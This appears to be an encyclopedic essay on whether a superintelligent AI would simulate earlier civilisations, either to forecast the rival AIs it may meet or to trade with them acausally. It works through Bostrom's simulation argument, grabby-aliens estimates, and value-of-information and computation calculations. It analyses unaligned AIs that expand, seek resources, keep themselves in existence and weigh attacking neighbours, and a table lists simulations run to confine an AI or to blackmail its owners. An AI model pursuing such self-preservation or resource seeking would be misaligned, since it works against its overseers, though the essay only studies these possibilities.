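# Would an AI simulate past civilisations to predict other civilisations or to trade with them acausally?

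## The simulation argument and the question of motive

The simulation argument is a probabilistic argument about whether the world we observe is a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in the early 2000s. It starts from the premise that a technologically mature civilisation would have enough computing power to run enormous numbers of detailed simulations of earlier civilisations, with conscious people inside them. If such simulations are common, most people with experiences like ours live in one. The argument leaves open why anyone would run them.

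One family of answers concerns superintelligent AI, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such an AI might simulate civilisations that have not yet built superintelligent AIs, in order to learn what kinds they tend to build. It could want to know this because it expects to meet some of those AIs in space (the forecasting motive) or because it hopes to cooperate with AIs it can never meet (the trade motive). The trade motive rests on acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other, in which each agent acts on its reasoning about what the other will choose. Under either motive, the civilisation in a past-civilisation simulation may be the AI's own past or one that merely could have existed in base reality, the world that nobody is simulating.

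### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, takes one assumption from the philosophy of mind, substrate-independence. This is the view that a mind requires the right kind of computation but no particular material, so silicon could support experience just as neurons do. He needs only the weaker claim that copying the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would in fact produce experience. Anyone who rejects even this can reject the simulation argument, because on their view simulated people would not be conscious.

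The next step is to estimate how much computation a simulation would need. A simulator would have to compute only enough of a universe that the inhabitants notice nothing odd, so most of the computation would go into simulating their brains. Bostrom estimates that the entire mental history of humankind would take roughly 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> operations. (The factors he lists multiply out to about ten times that, which makes no difference to the conclusion.) He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. One such machine could simulate that entire mental history in a tiny fraction of a second, and a mature civilisation might build a great many of them.

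He then defines three quantities. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to a "posthuman" stage, where they have most of the technology that physical law permits. Let $f_I$ be the fraction of those that are interested in running "ancestor-simulations", simulations of their own evolutionary history or variations on it, and have the means to do so. Let $N_I$ be the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

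$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P \, f_I \, N_I}{f_P \, f_I \, N_I + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for the unsimulated history. Population size cancels out because Bostrom assumes that each simulation holds, on average, as many people as an unsimulated history.

Suppose that one civilisation in ten reaches maturity, that one in a hundred of those wants to simulate its past, and that each of these runs a million simulations. The product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and $f_{sim}$ is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. It would fall to one half if only one mature civilisation in 100,000 wanted to simulate its past, and to one per cent if only about one in ten million did.

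Since $N_I$ could be far larger than a million, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom needs one more principle to get from the third alternative to a belief about oneself. He calls it the bland indifference principle, and it applies only if you have no information about whether you live in a simulation. In that case, if x per cent of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, you should think it x per cent likely that you do. He compares this with a stretch of "junk" DNA that has no visible effects and that x per cent of the population carries. Until you are tested, you should think it x per cent likely that you carry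 it, however much you differ from the carriers in other respects.

None of this shows which of the three alternatives is true. In 2003, Bostrom suggested splitting credence roughly evenly among them. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he still gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to put a number on it.

### Why the second alternative turns on motive

The first alternative is about survival, while the second is about what very powerful agents want. The second is demanding because interest in running simulations must be rare enough to offset the number that the interested few would run. A handful of enthusiasts in one civilisation could outweigh the indifference of thousands of others. Bostrom argues that the second alternative requires practically all advanced civilisations to converge, either because they contain no one with both the wish and the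 resources to run simulations or because they reliably stop those who have them.

Bostrom considers two reasons why advanced civilisations might not run ancestor-simulations. The first is that they might all come to regard the simulations as wrong because of the suffering inside them. Bostrom doubts that creating a human race is clearly immoral, and adds that a shared moral view would not prevent simulations unless it could be enforced everywhere. The second is that posthumans might lose the desire to run them. The scientific value of simulating ancestors could be negligible to them, and there may be more efficient ways to get pleasure than playing games about history. Harris defends this second explanation in *The simulation argument reconsidered* and concludes that the argument lends little support to the claim that we live in a simulation.

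The forecasting and trade motives bear on the remark about scientific value. If a superintelligent AI could learn something it needed to know about other AIs by simulating young civilisations, the simulations would have a practical use that did not diminish as the AI became more intelligent. One of Bostrom's two routes to the second alternative would then be much weaker. Whether the simulations would be informative is a separate and difficult question.

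### Simulators who are not our descendants

Bostrom's evidence that anyone would want to run ancestor-simulations comes from human beings. Many people would run them today if they could, and he imagines descendants who share that wish and have the means to act on it. The simulators in his paper are therefore a later stage of the civilisation they simulate.

Bostrom limits his argument to ancestor-simulations, though he allows that simulators might create people quite unlike their own ancestors, in worlds quite unlike their own. He set this limit because it is less clear that any principle of indifference applies across observers who differ greatly from one another. He sees no obvious way to estimate how closely our simulators might resemble us, "other than perhaps by speculating on the motives for creating simulations".

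Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, drop the restriction. Their "Universal Simulation Argument" has only two alternatives: we live in a simulation, or simulation-makers of every kind are absent or extremely rare across the universe. This version is harder to escape because other civilisations could simulate humans even if we went extinct or our descendants developed scruples about doing so. Turchin and colleagues accept, however, that if our extinction were inevitable, it would suggest that other civilisations are fragile too.

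However, if the simulators are strangers, as the wider argument allows, we can't use human curiosity or nostalgia to predict what they would do. We then have no obvious reason to expect them to simulate anything resembling our world. Writers on this subject have mostly replaced the appeal to human tastes with an argument about AI.

An unaligned AI is one whose goals are not those of the civilisation that built it. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that wants only to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips, which stand for any goal its makers would find pointless. Such an AI has no ancestors to feel sentimental about and no use for entertainment. It would still have instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing for the sake of almost any final goal. These include acquiring energy and raw materials, staying in existence, and gathering accurate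 information about anything that might get in its way. The claim that very different agents will pursue the same instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence.

If information about other superintelligences is useful for nearly every final goal, then nearly every superintelligence has some reason to gather it, including those that care nothing for history or for us. This lets us reason about a simulator without knowing its values. It also complicates the original three alternatives. A civilisation destroyed by its own unaligned AI has, on a natural reading, gone extinct before becoming posthuman, and so counts towards the first alternative. But the AI it leaves behind has posthuman computing power and, possibly, a reason to run simulations.

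Instrumental convergence can explain why an AI would want some information, but not how much computation it would use to get it. The information might not be worth a galaxy's output of computation, and simulating people might not be the most efficient way to obtain it.

### How the two motives were proposed

The forecasting motive is about as old as Bostrom's argument. Turchin and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by the philosopher Barry Dainton, *Innocence Lost*, for the idea that simulating many possible civilisations would give an estimate of how such civilisations are distributed through the universe. On this view, the simulator chooses which civilisations to simulate based on what it can learn from them about others.

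The next version came from online discussion. It was blunter about the danger and gave the survey a defensive purpose. In 2012 a commenter, who claimed to have proposed the idea the year before, wrote that superintelligences would simulate their own origins to avoid falling victim to expansionist aliens.

In the same year Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much work on AI risk, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He suggested that superintelligences would simulate one another's origins as efficiently as they could, by re-running history from branching points. He described the purpose as communication, and at least one listener wondered whether he meant acausal trade. The motive he described is somewhere between prediction and trade, because his superintelligences want to deal with each other and not only to arm themselves.

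Turchin and colleagues gave the name "Fermi simulation" to one that an alien intelligence runs to resolve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a civilisation sees no sign of any others. They gave the name "singularity simulation" to one that models the arrival of self-improving AI under varied starting conditions. Their reasons for running singularity simulations include learning how AIs are distributed in the physical universe, and learning about AIs beyond any possible contact in order to trade with them acausally. Theirs is the clearest early statement that the same simulations could be run for either motive.

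The AI researcher Richard Ngo has since connected the trade motive to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a form of acausal cooperation that relies on the correlation between similar reasoners and does not require predicting any one partner in detail. He added the question of whether the need for information about other civilisations' values could make simulated minds a large share of all future minds.

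The fullest case for the forecasting motive is a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, argue that a paperclip maximiser is probably simulating us to find out what sort of superintelligence we will create. They reduce the argument to four premises:

- We are likely to create a paperclip maximiser.
- Humans are not too unusual among technological species, so paperclip maximisers often come into existence.
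- Instrumental convergence will lead these AIs to spend significant resources on working out which other superintelligences they will eventually encounter.
- We should expect to find ourselves in whichever class of simulations holds the most observers like us.

They suggest that an AI that knows what its rivals are likely to be can decide how many resources to devote to military capacity. They add that AIs able to infer each other's values could avoid wars and begin to trade before they meet. This is close to acausal trade, but differs because these partners expect to come into contact eventually.

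The third premise supplies the motive and does not depend on the first. As one reader of the post objected, an AI that shared its makers' values and was expanding through space would want the same forecast. Misalignment still matters, because an AI that cared about the people inside its simulations might refuse to run them or look harder for another method, while a paperclip maximiser would not hesitate. Miller and Turchin's follow-up, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* (July 2025), is an open letter that assumes the thesis and pleads with the supposed simulator to keep the simulation running.

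### Other reasons to simulate a civilisation

Forecasting and trade are only two of many possible motives. Turchin and colleagues list the purposes for which an advanced civilisation or AI might create detailed simulations, and guess how many runs some of them would take.

| Purpose | What the simulator gets from it | Number of runs that Turchin and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Confining a new AI | A virtual world in which to keep it | Tens to thousands |
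| Unsettling an AI's owners | Owners who cannot tell whether they are real or simulated, and so are open to blackmail | Tens to thousands |
| Working out human values | A goal for an AI that nobody can write down directly | A few |
| Producing training data | Material for building new AIs | Probably not very many |
| Singularity simulation | Knowledge of other AIs, or influence over them | Perhaps trillions, for influence |
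| Fermi simulation | An estimate of how civilisations fare and which AIs they build | No figure |
| Research on history | Knowledge of how events might have gone otherwise | No figure |
| Resurrection | The return of people who have died | Possibly one |
| Entertainment | Amusement for the simulator | No figure |
| Control over observers' experience | A world in which most observers are happy or safe | No figure, but large by design |

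Turchin and colleagues think it might take trillions of simulations to make every potentially dangerous AI unsure whether it is in a simulation, and so reluctant to do harm. This is the only very large number in the table, and it applies to neither prediction nor acausal trade. A forecast or a trade might need far fewer runs. All the figures are guesses without a derivation, so Turchin and colleagues' conclusion that scientific, resurrection, observer-control and entertainment simulations are the likeliest deserves caution.

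Others have suggested further motives. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* describes simulations as a promising tool for research into reducing risks, which a well-meaning civilisation could also want to do. A reader commenting on *Our Reality* suggested that our simulators might be trying to solve philosophy and want to see how other civilisations approach it, partly to check for their own blind spots. Miller and Turchin say that one way their thesis could fail is if simulations are run for other reasons.

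### Whether an AI would simulate, and whether we are simulated

*Our Reality* argues both that an AI would have reason to run simulations like this and that we are probably in one. These claims need different evidence, though it is easy to treat the first as establishing the second.

The first claim is about an agent's interests, so it depends on what the agent stands to learn, what that knowledge is worth to it, and whether a method that uses fewer resources would do. It can be true even if the agent runs very few simulations, or runs them so coarsely that nobody inside is conscious, a possibility that Miller and Turchin concede. The second claim is about proportions. Riley Harris, summarising Teruji Thomas's working paper *Simulation Expectation*, points out that Bostrom's reasoning can only be as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber the rest.

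Bostrom's formula shows that the questions of whether AIs run such simulations and whether we live in a simulation can have very different answers. Suppose one civilisation in a million gives rise to an AI that wants a forecast, and each such AI runs 10,000 full simulations, with conscious inhabitants, before it has learned enough. All of those AIs act on the motive, but the product of the formula's three terms is only 0.01, so about one per cent of people in our position live in simulations of this kind. Conversely, if mature civilisations mostly simulate their past for amusement or to bring back their dead, we could well be living in a simulation even if no AI has ever considered its rivals.

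## Why an AI might want to forecast the AIs it will meet

The forecasting motive applies to an AI that controls its home world and has begun to spread through space, or soon will. The case for it has four premises:

1. The AI gains from having more matter and energy, so it expands.
2. It expects to meet other AIs that are expanding too.
3. What it should do now depends on what those AIs are like. This includes how much to spend on defence, how fast to expand and whether to prepare for trade.
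4. A better forecast of what they are like is worth more than it costs.

An AI has a motive to forecast the AIs it will meet only if all four conditions hold. It could have strong reasons to expand and still gain nothing from a forecast, either because nobody else is within reach or because it would act the same way whoever it met.

### Why an AI would expand

The usual reason to expect an AI to expand is instrumental convergence. An AI whose goal has no upper limit, such as a paperclip maximiser, can always use another galaxy. An AI with a modest goal, such as keeping one planet as it is, has less use for raw materials but may still want territory for safety. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) quotes Miller and Felton's argument that even a peaceful species should colonise its surroundings, because a hostile species could evolve on some distant planet.

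*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to expect civilisations to expand that does not depend on anyone's motives. Species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to spread into unoccupied territory when it offered resources, and selection has favoured behaviour that helped them do so. Across very large distances, a decision to stop in one place rarely stops the spread everywhere else. Hanson and colleagues accept that the chance of any one civilisation starting such an expansion might be tiny, but the few that did would still have most of the effect on the universe.

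The premise about expansion is fairly safe, because the simulator only needs to forecast the AIs that reach its borders. It doesn't matter how many others stay at home. The AIs it meets are therefore a biased sample of all AIs, more likely to be expansionist and to have started early. *Our Reality* argues that an AI that starts earlier fills more space, so the simulator should give more weight to civilisations that arose early. In simulations by Hanson and colleagues, the earliest expanders also tended to hold the largest volumes.

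### Whether it would meet anyone

Hanson and colleagues call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. They assume that civilisations like ours do not arise inside that space. They estimate each of their model's three parameters from data.

One parameter is the number $n$ of "hard steps" in the evolution of advanced life, which are transitions so unlikely that the average wait for each is much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time $t$ grows as $t^n$. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle value for the power, so doubling the available time multiplies the chance by 64. Most advanced life should then appear long after today, on planets around stars that outlive the Sun, which makes humanity look strangely early. Hanson and colleagues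 explain this by a deadline. If expanders will soon fill the universe, a civilisation can find itself in empty space only if it arises before that happens.

The other two parameters are how often expanders appear and how fast they travel. Hanson and colleagues estimate the first by treating our own date as typical of the dates on which expanders begin. They estimate the second from the absence of altered regions in our sky, since we would probably see some if expanders moved slowly. They conclude that expanders already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. On these figures, if our descendants or an AI from Earth expanded, they would meet another expander in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

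In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that there may be nobody to meet. They criticise a common argument, found for example in Naudé's paper: there are so many planets that even if intelligent life arose on only one per cent of them, the universe would hold billions of civilisations. Nobody knows the true percentage to within many orders of magnitude, and using a single guess hides that uncertainty.

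"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to illustrate the mistake of relying on single estimates. The product of the factors is the chance that a star has a civilisation. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives one star in a billion, or about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy about 21 per cent of the time.

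Real uncertainty is far wider, especially about how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues use probability distributions meant to reflect current science, and find a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. This rises to between 39 and 85 per cent when they account for the fact that we have seen no other civilisations. The same evidence raises the chance that we are alone in our galaxy from 52 per cent to between 53 and 99.6 per cent.

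The low ends of those ranges come from radio searches of nearby stars, which have covered little. The high ends rest on the observation that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, although most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years. That observation is only strong evidence if civilisations that can expand usually do. So the first two premises are in tension, because the more confident we are that AIs expand, the more the absence of any AI here suggests that there are few to meet. Hanson and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that we could not have arisen in a region that expanders already held, so finding ourselves in an unoccupied one is little evidence about the rest of the universe.

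The two papers also measure different things. Sandberg and colleagues estimate how many civilisations exist now, but an expanding AI could also meet civilisations that don't exist yet.

A later replication of the grabby aliens model found that whether we should expect neighbours depends on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains credibility in proportion to the number of observers like us that it predicts. This makes future neighbours almost certain, because worlds where life arises easily contain more such observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, a hypothesis gains credibility if it makes our situation typical. The replication then gave about 85 per cent confidence that no expanders lie in the part of the universe we could ever affect. This contradicts the result of Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly use the same assumption.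 The replication's finding reverses if planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. An AI with good telescopes and a mature biology could probably determine whether they can, so it may be much less uncertain than we are.

The accelerating expansion of space also limits which AIs can meet. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* points out that if a cosmological constant (a fixed energy of empty space) drives the acceleration, less and less of the universe will remain observable. Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could reach only about 4.5 per cent of the volume of the observable universe. Two AIs can meet only if the regions they can reach overlap. The neighbours that Hanson and colleagues predict are easily close enough. Sandberg and colleagues think the nearest civilisation could well be out of reach forever, and *Our Reality* lists this among the ways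 its thesis could be false. An AI that concluded it could never meet another would have no motive to forecast what others will be like, though it could still have a motive to trade with them acausally, which requires no contact.

### Why telescopes may give little warning

An AI that waits until it sees its neighbours might get little warning, because a fast expander arrives soon after its own light. Suppose an AI begins expanding from a point one billion light-years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Observers here see no sign of it for a billion years. When the first signs appear, the frontier has already covered 99 per cent of the distance, and it arrives about ten million years later.

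By the same arithmetic, an empty sky is weak evidence that the universe is empty. If expanders set out a billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light, we could now see those that started within a billion light-years of us, but those that started within 990 million light-years would already be here. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so only three per cent of the visible region could contain an expander that had not yet arrived. The table gives the figures for three speeds, leaving out the expansion of space.

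| Speed of the expander | Warning from a start one billion light-years away | Share of the visible region from which an expander would not yet have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1 billion years | 87.5% |
| 90% of light speed | 111 million years | 27% |
| 99% of light speed | 10 million years | 3% |

Telescopes are useful if expanders move at moderate speeds. Hanson and colleagues work out a scenario in which they move at half the speed of light, and at least three quarters of them can already see another expander when they start. We see none, which is why Hanson and colleagues think expanders move faster than that. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on *grabby aliens* lists a 2021 post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled *Once we can see them, it's too late*.

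Expanders may also be hard to recognise. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) finds that its models are consistent with fast expanders being either absent or present but unobservable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without a conspicuous frontier, so the evidence against bright, galaxy-spanning civilisations does not rule out such machines. If so, Hanson and colleagues' estimate of expansion speed loses its support, because it assumes that we would have noticed expanders.

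Ten million years gives an AI plenty of time to think, but it may not be enough to redo decisions it made hundreds of millions of years earlier about where to send probes and what to build in each galaxy. A telescope would mainly show where the neighbour is and how fast it moves, and it would be much harder to see what the neighbour wants and whether it keeps agreements.

### What a forecast would change

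A forecast has practical use only if it could change one of the AI's decisions. The three decisions in the premise differ a good deal in how much they depend on the forecast.

How fast a civilisation should expand depends mostly on where its neighbours are and when they started. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models civilisations that each want as much of the universe as they can get. He finds that almost any plausible sighting of another expander means that one's own expansion will be cut short somewhere. Better technology does not always help, because past a certain point a higher practical speed limit benefits the civilisation that started first more than the one that started later. An expander can even be trapped between two others, so that it meets a border in every direction. A civilisation can work all this out without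 knowing what its neighbours value. For most goals it is probably best to expand quickly in any case, since others will take any space left empty.

How much defence the AI needs depends more on its neighbours' character. Without weapons, it could lose whole galaxies to neighbours that attack, but weapons waste resources that could have become paperclips if the neighbours respect borders. Preparing for trade is likewise worthwhile only if the neighbours keep agreements and want something the AI can supply.

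Even here, a forecast would not change the decision in some models of conflict. Naudé discusses the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu, that civilisations hide from one another and destroy any they find. In the game he presents, an alien civilisation has discovered Earth and can strike or hold back. A strike destroys the victim and gives the attacker a small gain by removing a possible threat. Peace is worth nothing to either side. If the aliens held back, Earth would do better by striking than by doing nothing, so the aliens strike first.

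Those payoffs make attack the best choice against any neighbour because they exclude gains from trade and retaliation, and assume that one attack is enough. If they were right, an AI would have no use for a forecast of its neighbour's character. But it is hard to believe that one attack would be enough against an AI spread across 100,000 galaxies. If peace is worth something or an attack can fail, the best choice depends on who the neighbour is. Naudé's account starts from what he calls the suspicion chain, the fact that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions. A forecast might reduce that uncertainty.

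Another objection comes from instrumental convergence. *Our Reality* concedes that all superintelligences might be predictable to one another because the same strategic reasoning leads them to act the same way. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples would each like the other's matter, and each has the same reasons to avoid a ruinous war. If goals make little difference to conduct, an AI could work out how to treat its neighbours from game theory alone. I think this objection is strongest for defence and weaker for trade, where the terms depend on what each side wants. It would fail if AIs still differed after reflection, such as in how much risk they accept or whether their makers gave them commitments they cannot drop.

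### What a forecast is worth

Decision theorists define the value of information as the difference between how well an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing and how well it expects to do if it chooses without learning it. In symbols, where $a$ is an action, $s$ is what the agent learns and $U$ is the outcome it cares about:

$$V = E_s\big[\max_a E[U(a) \mid s]\big] - \max_a E[U(a)]$$

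The value of a forecast is never negative, since the agent can ignore what it learns. It is zero if nothing the agent might learn would change its choice.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources and is sure to meet one neighbour. A strong defence uses 20 units and works perfectly. Without it, the AI loses 50 units if the neighbour is aggressive. The AI thinks it equally likely that 10 per cent or 50 per cent of neighbours are aggressive.

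| What the AI believes about the share of aggressive neighbours | Expected units if undefended | Units if defended |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 80 |
| 50% | 75 | 80 |
| Either, at equal odds | 85 | 80 |

Without a forecast, the AI stays undefended and expects 85 units. If it could learn the true share first, it would stay undefended when the share is 10 per cent and keep 95 units, or build the defence when the share is 50 per cent and keep 80. The average is 87.5, so the forecast is worth 2.5 units.

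Now suppose the chance of meeting anyone is only one per cent. Even if half of all neighbours are aggressive, the AI loses an average of 0.25 units by staying undefended, while the defence would use up 20. It stays undefended whatever it learns, so the forecast is worth nothing. With these numbers, the forecast has no value until the chance of a meeting passes 80 per cent. If we take the figures from Sandberg and colleagues as the AI's own odds, the chance that anyone is out there is at most 61 per cent, so the AI should not make the forecast.

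That threshold depends on how many units the defence uses and how many an attack takes. If the defence used 5 units and an attack took all 100, the forecast would be worth one unit at a 30 per cent chance of meeting someone. It would be worthless again if a meeting were certain, because the AI would build the defence whatever the forecast. So a forecast is most useful when the danger is serious enough to consider defending against but not so serious that the decision is obvious.

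The value also shrinks quickly if the forecast is unreliable. In the original example, suppose the forecast is always either "10 per cent" or "50 per cent". If it is right four times in five, it is worth 0.5 units. If it is right three times in four, it is worth nothing, because even after a forecast of "50 per cent" the AI does no better by building the defence than by going without. The forecast is therefore worth at most 2.5 units, minus the value of whatever the AI could have learned by easier means. How accurate a simulation could be, and what resources it would need, is a separate question.

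Still, a small fraction of a very large territory is a lot of resources. An AI that expects to hold 100,000 galaxies and faces the choice in the example could rationally use the resources of up to 2,500 of them for a perfect forecast. In the discussion under *Our Reality*, one commenter asked how often a civilisation able to run such a simulation would have anything to learn from it. The reply was that the simulation would take very few resources compared with the value of learning about potential enemies and trading partners. The example supports that reply only for an AI that is fairly likely to meet someone and has a decision that the forecast could change.

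### Whether the simulator must be unaligned

An aligned AI, one that shares its makers' values, would want the same forecast. It may have more to lose, because an attack would kill people as well as take matter. It might therefore devote more resources to defence and care more about knowing whether it needs to.

If the AI cared about the people it simulated, it would also count their suffering against running the simulation. In the example above, it would refuse a forecast worth 2.5 units if it judged their suffering to be as bad as losing 3 units. For this reason, *Our Reality* treats the amount of suffering in our world as evidence for an unaligned simulator.

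Commenters on the post questioned how far this restraint would go. One suggested that an aligned AI could simulate in detail only the people whose decisions shape the development of AI, most of whom seem to have lives worth living, and fake most of the suffering elsewhere. Another thought the suffering might be justified if the knowledge averted a greater disaster and there was no better way to get it. A third pointed out that an aligned AI might hold that existence is good despite moments of suffering, or might plan to compensate the people it had simulated with happy lives afterwards. An AI aligned with its makers can still run simulations that many of us would object to, if its makers' values allow them.

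Restraint by aligned AIs, like the scruples Bostrom considered, would greatly reduce the number of simulations only if nearly all expanding AIs shared it.

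## Whether simulation is a good way to make the forecast

An AI that wants to forecast its rivals might have better ways to do it than simulating their makers. The case for simulation starts from Miller and Turchin's claim in *Our Reality* that evolution can produce far fewer kinds of mind than there are possible kinds of superintelligent AI. An AI could hardly list every goal a rival might have and work out the odds of each. But its rivals all trace back to biological species, so it can simulate a sample of species, let each one build an AI, and record the results.

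Similar makers could still produce a wide range of AIs, because the goals of an unaligned AI may depend on details of how engineers trained it. Miller and Turchin say that unaligned AIs form a much larger set than aligned ones. Sampling can account for this variation because each run simulates the process through to the resulting AI, but the run then has to simulate the engineering accurately as well as the species.

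### What the simulator would do

The simulator might start with a young planet and wait for life to evolve, or with a species that already has cities and universities. Starting later takes less computation, but the simulator must invent a whole population with consistent memories, institutions and records. For simulations of this kind, Turchin and colleagues suggest a span of about 150 years, from the beginning of the twentieth century to the arrival of self-improving AI, arguing that most of the critical choices fall within it. The simulator could prepare one set of false memories and reuse it in many short runs.

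It then lets the civilisation develop. Bostrom says a simulator could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, nearly everything about distant stars, and most microscopic events until somebody looks at them. If anyone noticed an anomaly, the simulator could edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and run the scene differently. Such repairs could make a forecast less accurate, since changing an engineer's memory might change which AI the engineer builds. Miller and Turchin therefore expect people who work on AI to be less likely than others to notice or accept a real glitch.

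A simulation can still be accurate if its inhabitants suspect they are simulated, and an accurate one would include that suspicion. As one reader of *Our Reality* pointed out, influential people in unsimulated civilisations may suspect the same thing, and their suspicion may affect what they build.

Miller and Turchin expect a run to end when the civilisation loses control to an AI or makes sure that it will never build one. The simulator then classifies the AI by whatever matters to its own decisions, such as whether the AI would attack its neighbours or keep agreements with them. It also has to weight the results, because an AI that starts early and expands quickly will make up more of what the simulator meets. Let $x_i$ be 1 if run $i$ produces an aggressive AI and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the volume of space that the AI would come to hold. The estimated share of aggressive neighbours,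 by volume, is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If a handful of runs have enormous weights, the estimate depends mostly on them, and the simulator needs more runs to make it reliable.

### How many runs, and how much computation

Suppose that all the weights are equal and the runs are independent. If the true share is $p$, an estimate from $n$ runs has a standard error, or typical size of sampling error, of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To bring the standard error down to a fraction $r$ of the share itself, the simulator needs

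$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

For a share of one per cent and a standard error of a tenth of that, $n$ is 0.99/(0.01 × 0.01), or 9,900. The table covers other shares, again with a standard error of a tenth of the share. It assumes that each run takes 10<sup>36</sup> operations, which is Bostrom's upper figure for the entire mental history of humankind, and that the runs are done on his planet-sized computer, which performs 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second.

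| True share | Independent runs | Operations | Time on one planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 10<sup>38</sup> | 0.0001 seconds |
| 10% | 900 | 9 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 0.0009 seconds |
| 1% | 9,900 | about 10<sup>40</sup> | 0.01 seconds |
| 0.01% | about 1 million | about 10<sup>42</sup> | 1 second |
| 0.0001% | about 100 million | about 10<sup>44</sup> | 100 seconds |

Starting the simulation in the twentieth century would save less computation than one might expect, because so many of the people who have ever lived were alive recently. Bostrom's figure is based on 100 billion people living for 50 years each, or five trillion person-years. If an average of five billion people were alive during the final 150 years, that period would contain 750 billion person-years, or 15 per cent of the total.

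These figures count only the computation inside human brains. To sample species that never existed on its own planet, a simulator would also need to simulate evolution. Informal estimates of the computation needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence on Earth range from about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, if nervous systems account for nearly all of it, to 10<sup>60</sup>, if the simulator must track every molecule on the planet. One planet-sized computer could complete 9,900 runs in about 17 minutes at the low estimate, but would need about 300 trillion years at the high one. An AI with one such computer for every star in 100,000 galaxies could complete them in under 12 days even at the high estimate.

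Many runs might also end without a civilisation. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however unlikely that was. The simulator therefore cannot infer from its own origin what share of young planets would ever produce an engineer. If the share were one in a billion, it might have to start a billion times as many runs. An AI spread across many galaxies could still do this easily at the low estimate for evolution, but at the high estimate the runs could occupy all its computers for about 30 million years.

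Simulating the environment adds to the computation required. Most of the environment can be approximate, but Bostrom notes that a simulator may have to reproduce the inhabitants' computers down to the individual logic elements, because people can check a computer's output. He adds that the computers might eventually take more computing power to simulate than the brains. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the Bitcoin network performed around 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second in 2019, and think a simulator could not easily approximate it. Bostrom's lowest estimate for a human brain implies about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second for eight billion people. A civilisation on the verge of superintelligent AI would have much more computing power than one digital currency used in 2019, so the last few years of a simulation could require the most computation.

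The simulator only needs to estimate what share of civilisations turn out each way, so chaos is a smaller problem than it seems. Tiny differences in the weather or in a single brain can grow until two nearly identical civilisations have quite different histories. Turchin and colleagues think that even the most faithful simulation could not predict the real world, because of quantum uncertainty and complexity. But small disturbances don't bias the estimated shares if they push as many runs one way as the other. The estimate becomes biased if a simplified model makes some kinds of accident more common than they really are.

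### Rewinding instead of starting again

Tallinn (2012), in *Why Now?*, described how a simulator could avoid recomputing a past that several superintelligences share. Using a tree search, it would simulate one history through to a superintelligence, then back up a step and continue slightly differently to get another, then back up two steps, and so on. The branches multiply towards the end, so the number of simulated moments rises exponentially as each history approaches its superintelligence.

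Sharing history between runs can greatly reduce the computation needed. If a run from scratch uses one unit of computation, 100 runs that share the first 99 per cent of their history use 0.99 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.99 units in total, instead of 100. A simulator that runs 99 separate beginnings, with 100 branches from each, gets 9,900 endings using about 197 units.

Branching many simulations from the same beginning has no drawback for Tallinn's purpose. His superintelligences are looking for interesting partners to communicate with, and a good partner is no worse for closely resembling the previous one. But a forecaster has to count how often each outcome occurs, and these branches are not independent evidence because they share the same species, and perhaps the same rival states and religions.

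Statisticians measure the resemblance between branches from the same beginning with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the branches are no more alike than unrelated runs and 1 if they always end the same way. With $m$ branches from each beginning, $n$ endings in total give only as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent runs.

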